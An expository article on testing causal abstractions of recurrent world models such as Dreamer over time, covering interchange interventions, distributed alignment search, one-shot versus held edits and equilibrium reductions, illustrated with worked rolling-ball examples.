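# Causal abstraction over time in recurrent world models and their imagined rollouts

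## World models, imagined rollouts and causal abstraction

A world model is a learned network that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. World models come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. They are used there mainly to reduce the number of trials an agent needs, since the agent can run the model forward on the model's own predictions and learn from the simulated result. A recurrent world model does this by repeatedly applying one learned transition to a hidden state, the vector that it carries from one timestep to the next. A run with no new observations is called an imagined rollout, and the number of steps in it is the horizon.

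Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description fits a complicated system. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use it to test whether a network reaches its answer the way a small algorithm would, through a few named variables such as "the predicted outcome". They change a variable in the algorithm, change the matching activations in the network, and compare the outputs. The standard examples are networks that pass an input once through a stack of layers. In an imagined rollout, the predicted outcome could be stored in the hidden state at step 2, at step 9 or at every step between, so it is no longer obvious which activations to change.

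### The Dreamer design

The usual example of a recurrent world model is Dreamer, a series of reinforcement-learning agents. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third generation, which learned over 150 tasks with one configuration and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human data. Its world model keeps a state with a deterministic and a stochastic part. The deterministic part $h_t$ follows from the previous state and the previous action $a_{t-1}$:

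$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, z_{t-1},\, a_{t-1})$$

The stochastic part $z_t$ is a random sample (the sign ~ means "drawn from"), and its distribution depends on whether there is an observation $x_t$, typically an image, to draw on:

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \quad \text{during real experience}$$

$$\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \quad \text{during imagination}$$

Other small networks take $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input to predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the image. Because $f$ needs both $h_{t-1}$ and $z_{t-1}$, the hidden state of a Dreamer model is, strictly speaking, the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, though many experiments work with only $h_t$.

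*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the second generation, calls the sample from $q$ the posterior state and the sample from $p$ the prior state. The prior has to predict the posterior without access to the image. Training pulls the two distributions together by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. In the 2025 version, the penalty acts mostly on the prior (weight 1, against 0.1 on the posterior) and switches off once the divergence falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits. Training therefore allows a small gap, at every step, between what the model samples in imagination and what it would have inferred from a real image.

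An imagined rollout starts from a posterior state computed from stored real experience. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) writes out the loop that follows. A policy network (the actor in Dreamer) picks an action from $(h_t, z_t)$, the function $f$ computes $h_{t+1}$, and the prior supplies $\hat z_{t+1}$. The loop then repeats with the same functions. The decoder can turn each state into an image for people to view, but the rollout does not need it. The horizon is 15 steps in the second generation of Dreamer and 16 in the third. For demonstrations, Hafner and coworkers give the third-generation model 5 images and the full action sequence of an unseen video, and it predicts the next 45 frames.

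Dreamer's actor learns only from imagined rollouts, but in the real environment the agent samples actions directly from the actor, without lookahead. An experimenter can therefore change a rollout to study the world model's predictions, but the change affects behaviour only if the actor later trains on such rollouts or someone adds a planner that uses them.

Dreamer's encoder, as Oh points out, takes both the current image and $h_t$, so an intervention on $h_t$ can change how the model encodes the next image it receives. The encoder in Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 world model, an important predecessor, used only the current image.

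*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, a later model in the same line that replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, an architecture that processes a whole sequence at once. Recurrent versions are still in use. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) trains one, with a 256-unit deterministic state, directly on the 721-column input of a simulated visual system, and produces "dreams" of 5 real frames followed by 14 generated ones.

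### The rollout as a causal graph

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values by replacing their mechanisms with constants. The other mechanisms stay the same, so variables that depend on the fixed ones change with them.

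A neural network fits this definition because its activations are the variables and its weights supply the mechanisms. The network is the low-level model, and the high-level model is a simpler causal model proposed to explain it.

An imagined rollout can be drawn as a causal graph by unrolling it in time, with one column per step. The first column contains $h_0$ and $z_0$. Arrows run from both to the action $a_0$, and from all three to $h_1$ in the next column. From $h_1$ an arrow runs to $z_1$, from $h_1$ and $z_1$ to $a_1$, and so on to the horizon. Every column uses the same weights, because there is only one $f$ and one $p$. But nodes in different columns, such as $h_3$ and $h_4$, are separate variables, so an experimenter can set one and leave the other to its mechanism. Real experience would add an observation $x_t$ to each column, with an arrow into $z_t$. A rollout has no observations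 after its start, so everything in the later columns depends only on the starting state, the weights and the random draws.

The theory in *Causal Abstraction* leaves out probability, so an experimenter must choose how to handle the random draws. One option is to treat each draw as another input and hold it fixed across the runs being compared. The other is to average over several sampled rollouts, as Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) do in *When in Doubt, Think Slow* when they score a hidden state by the futures that follow from it.

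### Alignment and the interchange intervention

To compare the two models one needs an alignment: a map that specifies which activations carry each high-level variable and how to read its value from them. In the definition of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, every high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables, the groups do not overlap, and a leftover group holds all the activations that the explanation disregards. The high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is then an abstraction of the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition, for an input $x$ and an intervention that sets variables $I$ to values $i$, as

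$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the translation that the alignment provides.

Most settings of a network's activations have no translation. Nobody can tell what an arbitrary vector of numbers is supposed to mean in the algorithm. Interchange interventions get round this by borrowing values from another run. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the activations in question, then runs it on a base input and puts the recorded activations in place of the ones that would have arisen. The same swap in the high-level model gives the prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary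 agreement on the task, so what it adds comes entirely from pairs that differ. (Other graded measures exist, and some suit long rollouts better.)

The hierarchical equality task shows a swap at its simplest. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, "first pair equal" and "second pair equal", and checks whether they agree. Take (△, △, △, □) as the base and (□, △, △, △) as the source, and move the value of "first pair equal" across:

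| Run | First pair equal | Second pair equal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (△, △, △, □) | True | False | False |
| Source (□, △, △, △) | False | True | False |
| Base with the source's first-pair value | False | False | True |

Neither input gives True on its own. A swap that only copied the source's answer into the base run would produce False, so the True in the last row is a fairly demanding prediction.

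*Causal Abstraction* includes a network with hand-set weights for this task. Its first hidden layer has eight neurons, four aligned with each intermediate variable. Copying four activations from the source run into the base run changes the network's output to True, as predicted. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 base–source pairs for swapping one variable and 531,441 triples for swapping both from separate sources. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code that confirms the output matches the prediction in every case.

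### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network for logical AND. It rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees to give hidden values $h_1$ and $h_2$, adds them, subtracts 1.8 and returns True if the result is positive. It gives the correct output for all four input pairs. Suppose we align the first input's value with $h_1$, then run the network on the base input (0, 1) but replace $h_1$ with its value from the source input (1, 1). The AND algorithm predicts True, since both values are now 1, but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and returns False. The algorithm is still a sound explanation of the network, because rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees gives each input its own axis, and the same swap in those coordinates yields True.

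Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such coordinates. It learns a rotation $R$ of the hidden vector so that a high-level variable occupies its own subspace. A swap then keeps the base run's coordinates everywhere except in that subspace, takes the source run's coordinates inside it, and rotates back:

$$v_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(\text{Proj}_{\text{rest}}(R\,v_{\text{base}}) + \text{Proj}_{\text{variable}}(R\,v_{\text{source}})\big)$$

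where $v$ is the hidden vector and Proj keeps only the coordinates in the named subspace. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the network's outputs after swaps match the high-level model's predictions. The network's weights stay frozen throughout. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) puts the method in a slightly more general form, in which any learnable invertible function may stand in for the rotation, and an extra subspace takes up whatever activity makes no difference to behaviour.

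In a network trained on hierarchical equality with 16 neurons per layer, distributed alignment search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00 at the first layer, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. At the third layer, the learned rotation scored 0.50, which is chance, presumably because the two relations had by then merged into the answer. The result therefore depends on the layer, which the experimenter has to choose, along with the number of dimensions to allow. In a recurrent network, the experimenter also has to choose the timestep.

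Two further results from the same paper bear on how far to trust a high score. First, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the search on random, untrained networks. Small ones stayed at chance, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large enough random network contains some direction that happens to steer the output. Second, in a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they found a subspace that behaved perfectly as the variable "this word entails that word". A second rotation then split it into representations of the two separate words, so the subspace held the words and later layers computed the relation between them. In the equality network, the same check failed to split the "first pair equal" subspace. In a world model, a subspace labelled "the predicted outcome" might similarly hold,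 say, a position and a velocity from which the outcome can be computed.

### Decoding a quantity and using it

A more common way to look for a variable is to train a probe, a small supervised model that predicts the variable from the activations. Probes take little compute to train, and a successful one shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but not that the network's output depends on that information.

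In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use a small network to show that a probe can recover a value that the output doesn't depend on. The network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three hidden units, which hold $i + j$, $i + j + k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers $i + j$ without error, which might suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. An interchange intervention shows that it doesn't. If it did, replacing the first unit's value on the base input (1, 2, 3) with its value on the source input (4, 5, 6) would change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6.

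This problem can easily arise in world models. Dreamer's training rewards a state from which the decoder can rebuild the whole image, so a probe may well find quantities in that state that the actor and the reward predictor never use. An experimenter can also wrongly conclude that a variable is absent. As the AND network shows, a swap can fail because the experimenter picked the wrong coordinates, so one failed alignment is weak evidence of absence.

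### What time adds

Suppose a recurrent world model predicts a ball rolling toward a goal, and the proposed high-level variable is whether the ball goes in. A probe might read that outcome correctly from $h_3$ and every later state. An experimenter finds the subspace for the outcome, then replaces its value at step 5 of a base rollout with the value from a source rollout in which the ball misses.

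The effect of the swap depends on $f$. If the transition recomputes the outcome at each step from the ball's position and speed, $h_6$ holds the original value again, the swap leaves no trace, and the imagined ball goes in. This does not show that the variable at step 5 was unused, since the actor may have used it to choose $a_5$ before the next step overwrote it. If $f$ instead carries the outcome forward and later positions depend on it, one swap changes all the remaining columns, including parts of the state that the experimenter never touched. There is also an intermediate case, where the state after the swap combines a ball on course for the goal with a recorded miss. Ordinary runs may never produce such a state, and training gives little guide to what $f$ does with it.

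The edit can affect later states directly through $h$, through the next sample of $z$, and through the actor, which may choose a different action and so change the rest of the rollout. Replaying the base run's actions removes the effect through the actor. During real experience, each new image still comes from the base environment and counteracts the edit by correcting the state toward that environment, but a rollout has no such correction. Benfeghoul and colleagues apply such edits to a trained DreamerV3. Before the agent acts, they adjust $h_t$ by gradient steps, rerun the rollout from the adjusted state, and repeat, without changing any weights. Every later imagined state inherits the change to $h_t$, so the imagined futures can guide the adjustment. The procedure improved both image reconstruction and task performance in 3D navigation.

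The high-level model can have a separate outcome variable for each timestep or a single one that spans them all. The theory allows the second option. Bubble sort, for example, passes over a list repeatedly until it is in order, and *Causal Abstraction* merges the successive values at each position of the list into one variable. But intervening on a merged variable sets all of its parts together. For the rolling ball, that means replacing the outcome at every step of the rollout, which is a different experiment from replacing it only at step 5 and may well have a different result.

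## Theory: when one high-level variable can span many timesteps

If the rolling ball has no friction, the effect of editing its outcome once, or at every step, can be worked out by hand. The state at step $t$ is a position $p_t$ and a velocity $q_t$, and each step moves the ball by its velocity:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + q_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t$$

The outcome is the position at the last step of the rollout, $H$. Treat these two equations as the world model and $(p_t, q_t)$ as its hidden state. At step $t$ the ball still has $H-t$ steps to go, so the outcome is

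$$y = p_t + (H-t)\,q_t$$

Suppose $H = 10$ and a ball starts at position 0 with velocity 1, so that it ends at 10. The outcome is $p + 10q$ at step 0, $p + 5q$ at step 5, and $p$ at step 10, so the direction in the hidden state that gives the outcome changes with time. At step 5 the ball has $p = 5$ and $q = 1$. The correct direction for that step gives $5 + 5 = 10$, but the direction fitted at step 0 gives $5 + 10 = 15$. If an experimenter used the step-0 direction at step 5 to set the outcome to 15, the reading would already be 15, so the intervention would change nothing and the ball would still end at 10.

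The two directions are less than 6 degrees apart. Similar directions can therefore give quite different readings, and experiments are needed to determine whether a subspace fitted at one step of a trained network works at another.

### Four ways to align a variable with a rollout

The simplest alignment is a **fixed map**, which is the same at every step. It works for quantities that are not tied to a particular timestep, such as the velocity or the position three steps from now, which is always $p + 3q$. It fails for the position at step 10 unless the state also encodes the step count. If a third unit $k$ holds the number of steps left, $p + kq$ is correct at every step. But this map multiplies $k$ by $q$, so no rotation of the hidden state can isolate the position at step 10 in its own subspace.

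One high-level variable can more easily span many timesteps when the outcome has no deadline. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The lowest achievable probability of ever running out depends on the taxi's location, charge and passenger, but not on the step number. The method groups states that share the same reasons for satisfying or violating a chosen property, and the same grouping applies at every timestep. It has to analyse the whole decision process first. This is feasible for the 93 states of a taxi on a 3 × 3 grid, but hardly feasible for a hidden state of several hundred real numbers.

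A **step-dependent map** has a separate $\pi_t$ for each step, as in $\pi_t(p, q) = p + (H-t)q$. The high-level variable keeps the same meaning while its location in the hidden state changes. Using such a map requires either fitting a separate map for every step or having a rule for how the map changes.

A **window variable** is a single high-level variable for a group of steps. It might be the list of velocities from step 3 to step 7, or a weighted sum of them. The merged variables in the bubble sort example are window variables, since each contains the full history of a list position. Geiger and colleagues then keep only the value that the position settles on.

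That last operation leaves a **limit variable**, which records where the process ends up if it runs for long enough. The frictionless ball has no such limit, because its position grows forever. If friction halves the velocity at every step, the remaining distance is $q + q/2 + q/4 + \dots = 2q$, and the ball comes to rest at $p + 2q$. The direction $p + 2q$ is the same at every step, so a fixed map is enough to compute the resting place. The direction for the position at step 10 changes over time, from $p + 1.998q$ at step 0 to $p + 1.94q$ at step 5, and most of the change happens in the last few steps.

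### One-step consistency

Let $h$ be the hidden state, $F$ the world model's transition with its random draws held fixed, and $G$ the transition of the high-level model. One-step consistency is the condition

$$\pi_{t+1}\big(F(h,a)\big) = G\big(\pi_t(h),\,a\big)$$

In words, advancing the network and then reading the variable gives the same value as reading the variable and then advancing the high-level model. The frictionless ball satisfies it with a $G$ that leaves $y$ alone, since

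$$(p + q) + (H-t-1)\,q = p + (H-t)\,q$$

If actions push the ball, so that $q_{t+1} = q_t + a_t$, then $G$ has to add $(H-t-1)\,a_t$ to the outcome. A push of 1 at step 0 moves the final position by 9, and the same push at step 8 moves it by 1, so the high-level model needs its own step counter.

Consistency over one step gives consistency at every horizon, by induction. Start the high-level model at $v_0 = \pi_0(h_0)$, give both models the same actions, and let $v_{t+1} = G(v_t, a_t)$. The claim is that $\pi_t(h_t) = v_t$ at every step. At step 0 it is true by construction. If it is true at step $t$, then

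$$\pi_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) = \pi_{t+1}\big(F(h_t,a_t)\big) = G\big(\pi_t(h_t),a_t\big) = G(v_t,a_t) = v_{t+1}$$

and it is true at step $t+1$ as well.

Suppose an experimenter edits the rollout at step $k$, replacing $h_k$ with $\tilde h_k$ in the network and $v_k$ with $\tilde v_k$ in the high-level model. The induction can restart from step $k$ if the edits match, meaning $\pi_k(\tilde h_k) = \tilde v_k$, and if one-step consistency holds at $\tilde h_k$ and at every state that follows from it, including states that no ordinary rollout would visit. Each further edit restarts the induction under the same conditions.

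The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the ball has a third unit $r$, a copy of the velocity, which moves the ball in place of $q$, so that $p_{t+1} = p_t + r_t$ while $q$ and $r$ stay constant. In ordinary runs $r = q$, so the reading $p + (H-t)q$ passes the one-step test everywhere. If we set $q$ to 2 at step 5 and leave $r$ at 1, the reading jumps to 15, then falls to 14, 13, 12 and 11 over the next four steps, and the ball ends at 10, just as it would have without the edit. Checking consistency only on unedited rollouts would have missed this failure.

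If an actor chooses actions from the hidden state, the proof needs an extra condition. Either the high-level model must receive the actions the actor chose after the edit, or the actor's choice must depend on $h$ only through $\pi_t(h)$.

One-step consistency is also too easy to satisfy. For any deterministic world model with a fixed sequence of actions, we can define $\pi_t(h)$ as the outcome the model reaches when it runs from $h$ to the end. This map satisfies the condition exactly, even on edited states, with a $G$ that copies its input, regardless of what the network computes internally. The claim that a hidden state contains the predicted outcome at step $t$ is therefore informative only if $\pi_t$ is much simpler than the rest of the rollout, as a linear projection such as $p + (H-t)q$ is. A trained world model may not have such a projection for an outcome ten steps ahead. If it does,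 the two sides of the equation will probably agree only approximately, and the errors can add up over a rollout.

### The same outcome by different routes

Suppose the experimenter wants to raise the outcome from 10 to 15 at step 5. Any state with $p + 5q = 15$ achieves this.

| Edit at step 5 | State after the edit | Positions at steps 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
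| Position only | (10, 1) | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| Velocity only | (5, 2) | 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 |
| Along the reading direction | (5.19, 1.96) | 5.2, 7.2, 9.1, 11.1, 13.0, 15 |

Distributed alignment search would make the edit in the last row, since that edit leaves the perpendicular coordinate unchanged. If the high-level model contains only the outcome, all three edits are equally good. If it also contains the position at step 7, "set the outcome to 15" no longer has one definite effect, since that position could be 12, 9 or 9.1.

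This is an old problem in causal modelling. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with total cholesterol, which researchers once took to be a cause of heart disease. Some trials found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, one harmful and one protective, and diets that raise it by the same amount can raise different kinds.

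In a world model the route often matters, because the actor and the reward predictor take the intermediate states as input. One remedy is to include both $p$ and $y$ in the high-level model and change $y$ while keeping $p$ fixed, which here means editing the velocity. A general invertible map can separate the two variables, but a rotation cannot, because the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ are not perpendicular.

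### One-shot and held edits

A one-shot edit changes the state at one step and then lets the model run freely. A held edit imposes the change again at every step. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, provide a formal language that covers both. They give every intervention a time, writing $Y(n) \leftarrow y$ for "set $Y$ to $y$ at step $n$", and allow interventions on the same variable at several times. In one of their examples, a medicine cures a patient only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days, so neither a single dose nor a dose every other day works. An experimenter who tried only one-shot edits on an untreated patient would see no effect from the medicine.

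For the ball, the two kinds of edit may disagree. The table gives the ball's position at step 10, starting from $p = 5$, $q = 1$ at step 5. The held edits apply at steps 5 to 9.

| Edit | One-shot | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Set velocity to 2, no friction | 15 | 15 |
| Set position to 7, no friction | 12 | 8 |
| Set velocity to 2, friction halves it each step | 8.9 | 15 |

Without friction, the transition carries the velocity forward unchanged, so setting it again at each step has no further effect. Holding the position fixed overrides the transition, which would otherwise move the ball. With friction, a velocity set only once decays, so it must be set again at every step to stay constant.

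A one-shot edit therefore shows what the world model does with a changed value without further intervention, including whether it keeps the value. A held edit shows how the rest of the state responds when something outside the model keeps the value in place. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other, unless $G$ is known to leave the variable constant. $G$ does leave the outcome of the frictionless ball constant. Once $y$ is 15, it stays 15, so holding it there requires no further change.

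### Exact transformations and the order of interventions

One-step consistency is tailored to a process that repeats one transition. The general condition for two causal models to describe one system comes from Rubenstein and colleagues, who allow random inputs and attach to each model a list of permitted interventions. The map $\tau$ translates states, as before, and a separate map $\omega$ translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. The high-level model is an **exact transformation** of the low-level one if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

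$$\tau\big(P_{\mathcal L}^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_{\mathcal H}^{\,do(\omega(i))}$$

where $P^{do(i)}$ is the distribution of the model's variables after intervention $i$. In addition, $\omega$ must cover every intervention on the high-level list, and it must preserve order. Intervention $i$ comes before $j$ if $j$ fixes everything that $i$ fixes, at the same values, and possibly more. Editing the velocity at step 5 comes before making the same edit at steps 5 and 6.

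Without the requirement on order, two models can match in every distribution and still disagree about whether an intervention took place. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example with two causes that always cancel, $X_2 = -X_1$, and a high-level model that records only their sum. The sum is 0 when nobody intervenes, so one can make all the distributions agree by pairing the low-level system under no intervention with the high-level intervention "set the sum to 0". The high-level model then describes an intervention when there was none in the low-level system.

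The ball example also illustrates their other case. At step 5, setting the position to 10 while the velocity is 1 gives an outcome of 15. Setting the velocity to 2 as well gives 20. In the network, the second intervention is the first plus a change to the velocity. In a high-level model that contains only the outcome, the two become "set $y$ to 15" and "set $y$ to 20", which contradict each other. The distributions match for each intervention alone, but the high-level model cannot describe applying one on top of the other, which anyone who edits a rollout at several places needs to do.

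Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the definition of an exact transformation is still far too permissive. Consider two models, each with variables $X_1$ and $X_2$. In one, $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and the only permitted interventions set $X_1$. In the other, the variables are unrelated, and the only permitted interventions set both to the same value. Each model is an exact transformation of the other, even under a stricter definition that requires the transformation to work for every distribution of the inputs.

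The example does not involve time, but it reveals a problem for temporal models if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are one quantity at two successive steps. One model then retains the quantity and receives a one-shot edit, while the other loses it immediately and receives a held edit, which sets the value again at the next step. As long as $\omega$ may translate a one-shot edit into a held one, the definition cannot distinguish a network that stores a variable from one in which the value persists only because the experimenter keeps resetting it.

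To remedy this, Beckers and Halpern let $\tau$ determine $\omega$. A low-level intervention translates into a high-level one only if the low-level states compatible with the first map onto exactly the high-level states compatible with the second. This condition is strict. If the ball's position is fixed at 10 and its velocity is left open, $y$ can still take any value, so the edit counts as no intervention on $y$, although it changes the outcome of every individual run. The same problem arises in their example of a falling object, where the high-level model summarises velocity, height and mass as kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone counts as no intervention, yet it alters both energies. They preserve the abstraction by permitting only interventions that set all three quantities together. For the ball, the experimenter would have to set position and velocity as a pair, or first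 change coordinates so that $y$ has its own axis, as distributed alignment search does.

### When the process settles

The strongest positive result about time in this literature concerns limit variables. Rubenstein and colleagues consider a linear process

$$X_{t+1} = A X_t + E$$

in which $A$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor at each step. The noise $E$ is random, but the process draws it once and uses the same value forever. The permitted interventions are held edits, which fix some coordinates of $X$ at constant values for all time. They prove that this process reduces exactly to a model of its equilibrium, with one variable $Y^i$ for each coordinate:

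$$Y^i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}\,Y^j + E^i}{1 - A_{ii}}$$

The proof uses the fact that a contraction remains a contraction after adding a constant or holding some of its coordinates fixed. Applying the resulting map repeatedly converges to a single fixed point from any start. At that point $X_{t+1} = X_t$, and solving for each free coordinate gives the formula above. Rubenstein and colleagues note that the argument also works for nonlinear transitions, although the equilibrium equations are then available only in implicit form.

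A heavily damped variant of the ball example illustrates the theorem. Let $p_{t+1} = \tfrac12 p_t + \tfrac12 q_t$ and $q_{t+1} = \tfrac12 q_t + 1$, so that $q$ now pulls the position toward itself. Without intervention, both variables settle at 2. The equilibrium model consists of the equations $p = q$ and $q = 2$. Holding $q$ at 3 makes $p$ settle at 3, as the equilibrium model predicts. If $q$ is set to 3 only once, both variables drift back to 2. The permitted interventions could include such one-time edits, but $\omega$ would have to map each of them to "no intervention".

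An imagined rollout is likely to violate each of the assumptions. In a contraction, the effect of the starting state fades, whereas a rollout is meant to show what follows from a particular start. A contraction also has only one resting state, but a ball that may or may not reach the goal, depending on its speed, has two. Dreamer makes a new random draw at each step, and even if an experimenter fixes the sequence of draws, the differing values keep the state moving. The usual interchange intervention edits the state only once. A horizon of 15 steps may also be too short even for a model that does contract. If each step at least halves the difference between two states, almost none of an initial difference remains at the end, but if each step only guarantees a 10% reduction, about a fifth can remain.

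Part of the state could still have a limit variable. A world model could well contain a few units that settle quickly while the rest keep changing, as long as the changing units do not disturb the settled ones.

### When every step brings new noise

The assumption of constant noise looks like a technical convenience. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, show how much depends on it. They study two quantities, $X$ and $Y$, where $X$ influences $Y$ and not the reverse:

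$$X_{t+1} = \alpha X_t + E^X_t, \qquad Y_{t+1} = \beta X_t + \gamma Y_t + E^Y_t$$

The noise terms are now fresh at every step. One would like to summarise this process with a timeless model in which $X$ causes $Y$ with a certain strength. In snapshots of the running process, the regression of $Y_t$ on $X_t$ has the coefficient

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha\gamma}$$

If an experimenter holds $X$ at a constant value, each unit of $X$ moves the mean of $Y$ by

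$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\alpha = \gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the snapshots give 0.67 and the held edit gives 2. A model with a single arrow from $X$ to $Y$ and independent noise has one coefficient and cannot reproduce both. (A one-shot edit would give yet another answer. Raising $X$ by one unit at a single step raises $Y$ by 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 over the next four steps, after which the effect dies away.)

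*A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (Cinquini, Beretta et al., 2024) gives a starker example. Let $X$ be pure noise, and let $Y$ be half the previous value of $X$ plus noise. $X$ and $Y$ are then independent at any single timestep, even though $X$ causes $Y$.

The mismatch arises because a regression on snapshots relates $Y_t$ only to the current $X_t$, whereas a held edit also changes every earlier $X$. Anyone who fits a world model's high-level transition to snapshots of its hidden state, and then tests that transition with held edits, could easily make the same mistake.

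Janzing and colleagues repair it with a window variable. If one substitutes the equation for $Y$ into itself repeatedly, the result is

$$Y_t = \beta\,\big(X_{t-1} + \gamma X_{t-2} + \gamma^2 X_{t-3} + \dots\big) + \text{noise}$$

We call the whole weighted sum $X_f$. Then $Y_t$ is $X_f$ plus noise, both in passive observation and after any intervention that sets the sequence of $X$ values. With the numbers above, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and they add up to 2, which is the effect of the held edit. Since $Y_t$ depends on the $X$ values only through their weighted sum, we can speak of intervening on $X_f$ without specifying each $X$ separately. However, $X_f$ has to weight the past in a particular way that depends on $\gamma$, so a plain average over the window would not work.

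Cinquini and colleagues obtain a more general long-run result. They sum the deviations of a process from its mean, divide by $\sqrt{t}$, and prove that the distribution of this scaled sum converges to that of a linear causal model with the same causal graph. Their process can contain feedback loops, which Janzing and colleagues exclude. The interventions are again persistent. One kind adds a constant push from a chosen step onward, and another pulls a variable toward a target value with adjustable force. The effect of a constant push after any number of steps is the sum of the effects of single pushes at each step so far.

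That last property would be useful for world models, because we could predict the effects of held pushes from those of one-shot pushes. But the results of Janzing and colleagues and of Cinquini and colleagues both require a stable linear process, and a trained recurrent network need not be stable or linear. A linear approximation may be good enough for small edits near a particular rollout, but an interchange intervention that swaps in the value from a quite different run is seldom small.

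### Working backward from one outcome

All the results so far concern whether a proposed high-level variable fits. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) introduces targeted causal reduction, a method that starts with the outcome and learns the high-level variable that causes it. The method was designed for scientific simulations, which, like imagined rollouts, one can run many times while altering any variable at any step.

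The user specifies a target $Y$, a number computed from the simulation, such as a final position. The method learns one or more high-level causes $Z$ and a simple formula for $Y$ in terms of $Z$. Each cause has two sets of weights over every variable at every timestep. The reading weights compute the value of $Z$ from a run, and the intervention weights convert a set of low-level interventions into a change in $Z$.

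The interventions are shifts, which add an amount to a variable's ordinary value and leave its dependence on the past intact. Kekić and colleagues prefer them because an edit that fixes a value outright can hide the effect of another. If an experimenter sets the ball's velocity at step 5 and again at step 6, the second edit erases the first edit's effect on all later velocities, whereas two shifts would both affect them.

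Training minimises the consistency loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P^{(i)}(Y,Z)\;\big\|\;P^{(\omega(i))}(Y,Z)\big)\Big]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\hat P^{(i)}$ is the distribution of $Y$ and $Z$ computed from simulations under the shifts $i$, and $P^{(\omega(i))}$ is what the high-level model predicts. The loss is zero only if the transformation is exact for almost all interventions. Because it is an average over randomly drawn shifts, a low but nonzero loss is compatible with large errors on rare ones.

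Kekić and colleagues prove that linear simulations with Gaussian noise have exactly one single-cause solution with zero loss, up to rescaling, provided that the target does not feed back into its candidate causes. Their example is the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to X_4$, with $X_4$ as the target. The reading weights on the first three variables are (0, 0, 1), because only $X_3$ directly causes $X_4$. The intervention weights are (1, 1, 1), because a shift in any of the three variables reaches $X_4$.

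The solution for the ball follows the same pattern if one adds a little Gaussian noise to every step so that the proof applies. The final position is $p_9 + q_9$, so the reading weights fall entirely on step 9. Shifting the position at any step $t$ shifts the final position by the same amount, and shifting the velocity shifts it by $10 - t$ times as much. The intervention weights at step $t$ are therefore 1 and $10 - t$, which give the turning direction $p + (10-t)q$. The best place to read a variable can differ from the places where one can change it, and an alignment that uses a single direction at a single step for both will miss this.

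Kekić and colleagues also applied the method to a nonlinear simulation of a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The ball starts in the left valley, and friction is strong enough that it either stays there or crosses the hump once and remains on the right. The low-level variables were the ball's position and velocity at every timestep, the interventions were small random shifts of the velocity, and the target was where the ball ended up. The learned cause put its weight on the period when the ball either crossed the hump or failed to. The position just before the end would have predicted the result better, but by then shifts could no longer change it. An edit made at the timestep where a probe is most accurate may therefore come too late to affect the outcome.

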